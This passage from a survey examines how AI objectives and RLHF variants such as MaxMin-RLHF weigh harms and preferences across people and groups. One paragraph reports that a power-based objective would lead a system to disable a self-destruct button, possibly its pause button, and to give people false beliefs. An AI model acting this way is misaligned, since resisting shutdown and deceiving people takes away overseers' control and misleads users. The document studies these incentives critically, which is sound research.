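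The bottle results suggest that a steep curve helps when mistakes bring large penalties. The agent with the split curve had a better safety record than the threshold agent in eight of the nine versions where bottles broke, but a worse one in all nine where the agent could pick them up again. Smith and colleagues explain that breakages led to much larger penalties early in training, and a steep curve reacts fastest to large penalties. This also makes the agent slower to correct small, reversible mistakes.

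They also suggest that the system could ask a human for guidance when the curved rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other plan is usable. This might be rare with two objectives, but if harms to 1,000 people counted separately, almost every useful action could trigger a request unless the system ignored very small losses.

### Agents that consider who comes next

Alamdari and colleagues' robot cook, which should leave some milk for the next person, belongs to a line of work that involved several individuals. The original paper, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), multiplies the end-of-task term for other people's prospects by a "caring coefficient" that sets how much those people matter to the agent.

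The agent does not know exactly who will come next or what they will want, so it has a list of possible value functions. Each one, *V*, gives the future reward that someone could expect from a given final state, and has a probability *P*(*V*). The paper offers three ways to combine them:

- the average, which adds up *P*(*V*) × *V*(final state);
- the worst case, which takes the lowest *V*(final state) among all value functions with a probability above zero;
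- the loss-only version, which adds up *P*(*V*) × the lower of *V*(final state) and *V*(starting state), so that improvements earn nothing.

In one illustration, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each must walk to wherever the last one left it. Suppose the next three players will enter a corridor at positions 0, 1 and 10, the doll starts at 10, and the agent's own walking counts for little. An agent using the average leaves the doll at 1, where the total distance is 10 steps. Under the worst-case rule, it leaves the doll at 5, which raises the total to 14 but lowers the longest walk from 9 steps to 5. Under the loss-only rule, it leaves the doll at 10, because moving it would lengthen the third player's walk and the rule doesn't count the benefit to the other two. The agents in the paper differ in the same way.

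Like the largest-harm term in the Munich planner, the worst-case version ignores probability, so a value function with a one-in-a-million chance of being correct can determine where the doll goes. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version closer to maximin across people. It averages over each person's possible value functions, then takes the lowest average.

That version multiplies each person's expected reward by her caring coefficient before taking the lowest, which can prioritize the wrong person when rewards are positive. Suppose one person expects a reward of 5 and has a coefficient of 10, while another expects 20 and has a coefficient of 1. The products are 50 and 20, so the agent prioritizes the second person, who is better off and whom it was supposed to care about less. With rewards of −5 and −20, the products are −50 and −20, and the first person gets priority as intended. The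 rewards in the paper's simulated worlds are mostly costs, so the problem would not arise there.

In the main experiment, two agents in a gridworld must each build a box in a factory that needs a key, and there is only one key. When they work at the same time, the considerate agent behaves in one of three ways, depending on its coefficient for the other agent.

| Caring coefficient | Its own reward | The other's reward | Total |
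|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest coefficient of concern for the other agent, the agent leaves with the key and the other can't build its box. By returning the key, the agent loses 1 point and saves the other 90, so it does this once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Above 1, it also lets the other agent go first, losing 8 points and saving the other 8, which only changes which of them waits. A very small amount of concern is therefore enough to prevent almost all of the harm here.

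High coefficients can also give one person too much control. In another illustration, Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden, which is on the shortest route to an exit that the agent and Bob both want to reach. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, saving Alice 20 points counts for 200, so the agent also spends 50 points on a fence to keep Bob out, and Bob has to take the longer route.

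The numerical results are little help in choosing between aggregation rules, however, because the experiments had only one other agent, so there was nobody to weigh her against. Only the doll example separates the three rules, and it illustrates the best behaviour under each rather than testing what agents learn. Alamdari and colleagues report that more caring has the same general effect under their other formulas. They also acknowledge that they have no way to obtain realistic value functions, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

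### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham avoid part of the problem of scale by measuring what people can do instead of how satisfied they are. For each goal a person might have, their AI system estimates the probability that she could reach it. Because every probability lies between 0 and 1, nobody can claim a goal worth a million times as much as other people's. Squaring the probabilities and adding them up gives *X*, her effective number of goals. Two goals that she can reach with certainty give *X* = 2, while four that she can each reach with probability 1/2 give *X* = 1, so the measure favours reliable options.

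A person's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of *X*: 0 bits for one certain outcome, 1 bit for a choice between two and 3 bits for a choice between eight. The system tries to raise the sum of −1/*X* over everyone. Heitzig and Potham chose this curve to protect a person's last choice between two goals. Taking that choice away reduces her *X* from 2 to 1, which lowers the sum by ½. Someone else who can already choose between at least two goals contributes −½ or more, so giving him more power, however much, raises the sum by less than ½ and can't make up for her loss.

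This argument covers only one beneficiary. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is −½ − ½ − ½ = −1.5. If the system takes one person down to 0 bits and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum becomes −1 − ⅛ − ⅛ = −1.25. That is an improvement, so the objective now favours taking away the first person's last choice. (The full objective applies another curve to this sum, but that curve always rises and does not change the ranking.)

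The gains to others can also be very small if there are enough beneficiaries. With 999 of them, each needs to go from 2 effective goals to only slightly more than 2.002. This is the same tyranny of aggregation that lets a large enough audience outweigh Jones's injury.

A steeper curve can restore the protection for a given number of people. The general version of the objective uses −1/*X*^*ξ*, where *ξ* sets the priority for people with little power, and the version above has *ξ* = 1. Taking away someone's last choice then lowers the objective by 1 − 2^(−*ξ*), while gains to each of the other *n* − 1 people can raise it by at most 2^(−*ξ*). The loss always outweighs the gains if *ξ* is at least log₂ *n*. This threshold is 1 for two people, about 10 for 1,000 and about 33 for eight billion.

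But at *ξ* = 10, a person with four effective goals adds less than a millionth as much to the penalty as a person with one. The system would have almost no reason to expand anyone's choices beyond the first few, or to prevent the loss of any beyond those. A smoothed maximum has a similar problem.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their objective would encourage in several simple situations. A system dividing resources between two people would usually split them equally, unless power rises much faster than resources do. It would often ask for confirmation before obeying an irreversible command. But if the system had both a pause button and a button that destroyed it, it would generally disable the second, because people would lose its help permanently if it were destroyed. If it judged itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button as well. It might also give people false beliefs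 about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them reach more of their goals.

An objective that gives strong priority to the powerless can still reward a system for making itself hard to switch off, because it counts the system's help as part of people's power. A different priority curve would not necessarily remove such incentives.

The learning experiment was much simpler, with one robot and one human in a small gridworld. A locked door blocked the human's way to a green square. The robot did not know that the human wanted to reach the square, and learned only to increase the human's power, with any open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is good evidence that a system can learn to help without knowing what a person wants, at least in a tiny world. But the experiment did not test how the objective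 trades one person's power against another's, because with only one human, every rule that rewards more power ranks the possible situations at any given moment in the same order.

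## What happened when language models were trained for the worst-off group?

The simulated agents rarely had to weigh one person against another, but developers who train a language model on people's ratings have to, because raters disagree and usually all get the same model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then show raters pairs of its answers and fit a reward model to the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that have a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

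### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 80 of 100 raters always prefer a detailed answer and the other 20 always prefer a short one. A single reward model can reproduce this split by scoring the detailed answer 1.39 points higher (the natural logarithm of 80/20). If the language model starts out giving each answer half the time, then after training with optimization pressure *λ*, its odds of giving the detailed answer are 4 to the power *λ*. At *λ* = 1 it gives that answer 80% of the time, matching the raters. At *λ* = 3 it does so 98.5% of the time, so the 20 raters almost never get the answer they want.

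Many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes. This turns an 80 to 20 split into 100 to 0, which removes the minority's preference from the data before training begins.

A compromise answer can rank first even when most raters prefer another answer. With unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, reward learning ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose the majority ranks the answers detailed, medium, short, while the minority ranks them medium, short, detailed. If the majority is 55% of raters, the detailed answer wins 55% of its comparisons and the medium one wins 72.5%, so the medium answer ranks first. It stays first until the majority reaches two thirds of raters. If the majority is 80%, the detailed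 answer ranks first, winning 80% of its comparisons to the medium answer's 60%.

Real reward models are less flexible because they use the same parameters to score every answer. The survey describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. Even with complete data, such a model can rank answer B above answer A when every rater prefers A, which violates weak Pareto. Training mainly fits the features that matter in most comparisons, so the model can get a unanimous comparison wrong if that comparison depends on a minor feature.

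Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, measured the effect of averaging in a simulation. They programmed 60 raters, 20 to prefer concise answers, 20 detailed answers and 20 technical answers, and generated 971 comparisons. They fitted one reward model to all the data and, for comparison, a separate model to each of three clusters. The table shows how often the models' preferences matched each group's choices.

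| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Best served by one model | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6, but the order also reversed, and the group that the pooled model had served best came last. Gopinadh and colleagues call that group the majority and attribute the gap to its prevalence in the data. Since they assigned 20 raters to every group, conflict between the groups' tastes seems a better explanation than group size. The pooled model did worse than chance overall, as one might expect when it has to fit incompatible tastes.

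The study did not train a language model, and it scored each preference cluster with its own reward model. The results show that separate reward models predict people's preferences better, but they do not show what a single system should do when those predictions conflict.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave the best-known answer, which is to train for whichever group is worst off. (This is the method that a dishonest rater could manipulate in the earlier example.)

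The first stage learns one reward model per group. If nobody knows which rater belongs where, the algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains her choices, refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. The second stage trains a single language model to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group) − *c* × (KL divergence from the starting model),

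where *c* sets the penalty for drifting. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues also argue that one reward model cannot serve diverse groups. They define a group's alignment gap as the amount it loses by getting the pooled model instead of one trained for that group alone. They prove that this gap is at least a constant times *ε*(1 − *η*), where *η* is the group's share of the data and *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are. Since 1 − *η* is 0.8 for a group with 20% of the data and 0.99 for a group with 1%, the guaranteed loss barely depends on how small a minority is, though the actual loss may depend on it more.

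They call this an impossibility result, and it is a good reason to stop treating disagreement as noise. But it doesn't support maximin, because when two groups want different answers, any single language model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, falls short of what at least one of them wants.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. This helped the minority with little loss to the majority, because a short review can easily be positive.

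The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. As the ratio of majority to minority rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 42.0% for the minority and rose from 66.8% to 71.6% for the majority. The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the original Tulu2-7B's. The table gives the win rates on three datasets, each with two groups.

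| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, groups 1:1 | One reward model, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Compared with the 10:1 column, MaxMin-RLHF improved results for group B, the minority there, by 10 to 15 points. That comparison overstates the benefit, however, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of raters for MaxMin-RLHF's own reward models. The 1:1 column is a fairer comparison, and against it group B gained 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, chance alone could easily move one win rate by 7 points. All six rows favour MaxMin-RLHF, which is stronger evidence than any single row, but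 the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the minority supplies little data.

### Where the weight goes

In the example of 80 raters who want detail and 20 who want brevity, suppose each rater's reward is 1 for her preferred answer and 0 for the other, ignoring the drift penalty. If the model gives the detailed answer with probability *q*, the majority's average reward is *q* and the minority's is 1 − *q*. When *q* starts at 0.8, the minority is worse off, so every training update lowers *q* until it reaches 0.5. After that, the two groups alternate as the worst-off group, and each gets about half the updates.

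The objective ignores group size. A group of 20 raters counts as much as a group of 80, and a group of one would count as much as a group of 999.

*MPO* (2025) relates the max-min objective to the more common method of training on a weighted sum of rewards. The max-min objective is that same sum under the weights least favourable to the model. In the example, the loop settles on weights of one half each. A gentler version of the loop keeps explicit weights and, after each round, shifts weight towards the groups that are doing worse. With equal weights and rewards of 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, multiplying each weight by e^(−reward) and rescaling gives the majority a weight of 0.35 and the minority 0.65.

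Both versions compare reward levels across groups, but raters' choices do not reveal those levels. If the minority's reward model added 1 to every score, the minority's average would be 2 − *q*, the majority would always look worse off, and the loop would push *q* to 1. Where a programmer sets the zero point of each group's reward scale can therefore determine which group the model serves.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does without a reward model. It trains the language model directly on each group's comparisons and minimises the loss of the group whose choices the model predicts worst. Because this can damage average performance, it also offers a mixed objective,

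(1 − *χ*) × (weighted average loss) + *χ* × (largest group loss),

which has the same form as the earlier mix of average and largest harm. Suppose one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.70 on two equally weighted groups and another has 0.65 and 0.68. The second has the lower worst loss but the higher average, and it wins only if *χ* is above about 0.76.

Like other worst-case training, training for the worst-off group can favour a group that is merely hard to predict. If a group's members don't care which answer they get and choose at random, they can remain the "worst-off" group throughout training.

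### When the minority is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested the case that the Tulu2-7B experiment left out and found that MaxMin-RLHF often serves a minority worse as its share of the data shrinks. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Cutting a group's share of the data from 20% to 1% leaves a twentieth of the comparisons and makes the bound about 4.5 times as wide. When the minority is also the worst-off group, the language model is optimized against the least reliable reward model.

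The fix assumes that groups share some values. The reward model learns a layer of shared features from everyone's data and only a small set of separate weights for each group.

The experiments covered two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority that wanted brevity and a minority whose score was 70% positivity and 30% brevity. In the second, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school maths problems. Correct answers made up 20% of each group's score, and the rest of the score rewarded short solutions for the majority and detailed reasoning for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score, where higher is better.

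| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards, which no real developer has, scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

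On the reviews task, MaxMin-RLHF got steadily worse as the minority's share of the data shrank, and the repair declined less. The maths results were less consistent. MaxMin-RLHF did worst at a 5% share, not 1%, and the repair did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. A plausible reason is that shared features pull the minority's reward model towards the majority's preferences, which helps when the minority has hardly any data but hurts once it has enough. Mukherjee and colleagues also built a shared trait into both tasks. The repair would help a minority less if its interests opposed the majority's.

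They also calculate how many comparisons are enough to identify the worst-off group. Halving the gap between the groups can raise that number sixteenfold, although mistaking one nearly tied group for another should do little damage. They assume that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most evenly, which is roughly the group with the weakest preferences. This can't be true in general, because adding 10 to all of a group's rewards may stop it from being the lowest but leaves its ideal model unchanged. Where the assumption holds, max-min training gives priority to the people with the weakest preferences.

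### How far does training fall short of the best average?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines a separate question, whether ordinary training does well even by the sum rule. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users may get, on average, only a fifth of the utility that was possible.

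Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number *β* sets how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. When one answer is worth 1 to a person and the other 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time at *β* = 1 and 99.3% of the time at *β* = 5. Reliable choices bring back the problem that a strong preference counts for little more than a weak one.

Suppose a tenth of users badly need a safety warning in an answer, so the version with the warning is worth 1 to them and the version without it is worth 0. The other nine tenths find the warning a slight nuisance, so the version with it is worth 0 to them and the version without it is worth 0.05. At *β* = 5, the first group chooses the warning 99.3% of the time and the second group chooses the shorter version 56% of the time, so the shorter version wins 50.7% of all comparisons. A model that always gives the winning version would provide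 an average utility of 0.045, while one that always includes the warning would provide 0.1. Pooled training can therefore leave a minority badly off even when the sum rule would protect it.

If each user supplies a single comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)),

which is about 1.08 at *β* = 1, 2.5 at *β* = 5 and 5 at *β* = 10. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains a model whose answers a random user would prefer, at least half the time on average, to those of any rival model. In the example it would still drop the warning, since the shorter version wins the vote. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about *β* for large *β* when the model may move freely, and it can grow exponentially with *β* when the model has to stay close to its starting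 point.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced that exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. For a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to *β* × *B*, where *B* is an upper limit on the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. If some answers are up to 20 times as common in one set as in the other, *B* is about 3. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

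RLHF therefore avoids the most alarming result, and developers can act on this by collecting comparisons on answers the model actually produces. The paper's title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which is fair only in comparison with other methods that use the same data. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further and suggests that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. But the guarantee weakens as *β* grows, so cases like the one in the warning are still possible.

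This is consistent with the finding that averaging neglects minorities. If 80 raters want detail and 20 want brevity, always giving the detailed answer achieves the highest possible average, 0.8. Its distortion is therefore 1, the best possible value, even though the minority gets nothing. When training misses the best average, people also share the loss unequally. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that users whose preferences favour the better model lose, while users with the opposite preferences gain. For example, dropping the warning makes a tenth of users lose 1 each and everyone else gain 0.05.

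*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups. Its method takes a list of groups fixed in advance, which may overlap, and trains a model whose answers can depend on which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, the method meets the limit of Gölz and colleagues within every listed group at once. It also approaches a distortion of 1 for any group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

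Much of the advantage comes from being able to give different users different answers. If half the users value only one answer and half value only another, a model that treats everyone alike averages at most 0.5, while one that gives each half the answer it values scores 1. A chatbot can adjust the length of its answers to each group in this way, but a system choosing between options A and D has to pick one outcome for all 1,000 people.

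### From groups to individuals

All these methods score how much groups like a model's answers, but a safety objective has to score harm to individuals. The two scores differ whenever harm varies within a group.

Suppose a designer splits the 1,000 people in the running example into two groups of 500 and applies maximin to the groups' average harms.

| Option | Average harm in the group with the one singled-out person | Average harm in the other group |
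|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0 |
| B | 50.02 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| D | 10.06 | 10 |

The order from best to worst is now A, D, B, C, the same as under the sum rule. The victim's 60 points barely change her group's average, and D overtakes A only if her group has at most two members. How close the objective is to maximin therefore depends on how the designer draws the groups. A developer could truthfully advertise a model as trained for the worst-off group while a person in a well-off group suffers severe harm that no group score reflects.

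Dividing users into smaller groups protects individuals better, but the groups soon have too little data. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, a group's error depends on the number of comparisons its members supply. A group with 1% of users needs 20 times as many comparisons collected from all users as a group with 20% to reach the same accuracy. If each user supplies one comparison, a group of one person has only one data point.

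Demographic labels don't solve this. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that one person's preferences change with context. They propose learning a small set of weighted reward models without defining groups. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, the models that score that answer higher should hold 80% of the total weight. A developer can then train a language model on each reward model and offer users several answers or let them pick one.

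This records disagreement more faithfully than a single reward model, but it can still leave out rare views. The method keeps the average squared error small, and ignoring a view held by 1% of raters adds only 0.0001 to that average on the comparisons where the view matters. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove the reward models that differ most from the population and lose only a limited amount of accuracy. They intend this as protection against extreme views, but in a safety objective, a removed model might be the only one that represents the person being harmed.

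Collecting more information from each rater would help. When each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same 50–50 vote as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, for this reason, no method can reliably optimize an egalitarian objective from such data, even in simple models. A second comparison from each rater can be enough under fairly mild conditions. In the simplest case, an indifferent rater who chooses afresh each time gives the same answer twice only half the time, while a rater with a strong preference nearly always does. Asking raters to choose the best of three answers can also work, and the time they take to decide gives some information about how much they care.

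Even with better questions, ratings reflect only the views of the people who are asked. If a user asks for help that would injure a third person, the user may rate the answer highly, and the injured person's view isn't counted in any group's score unless she is also a rater. MaxMin-RLHF would protect her only if some group of raters objected on her behalf.
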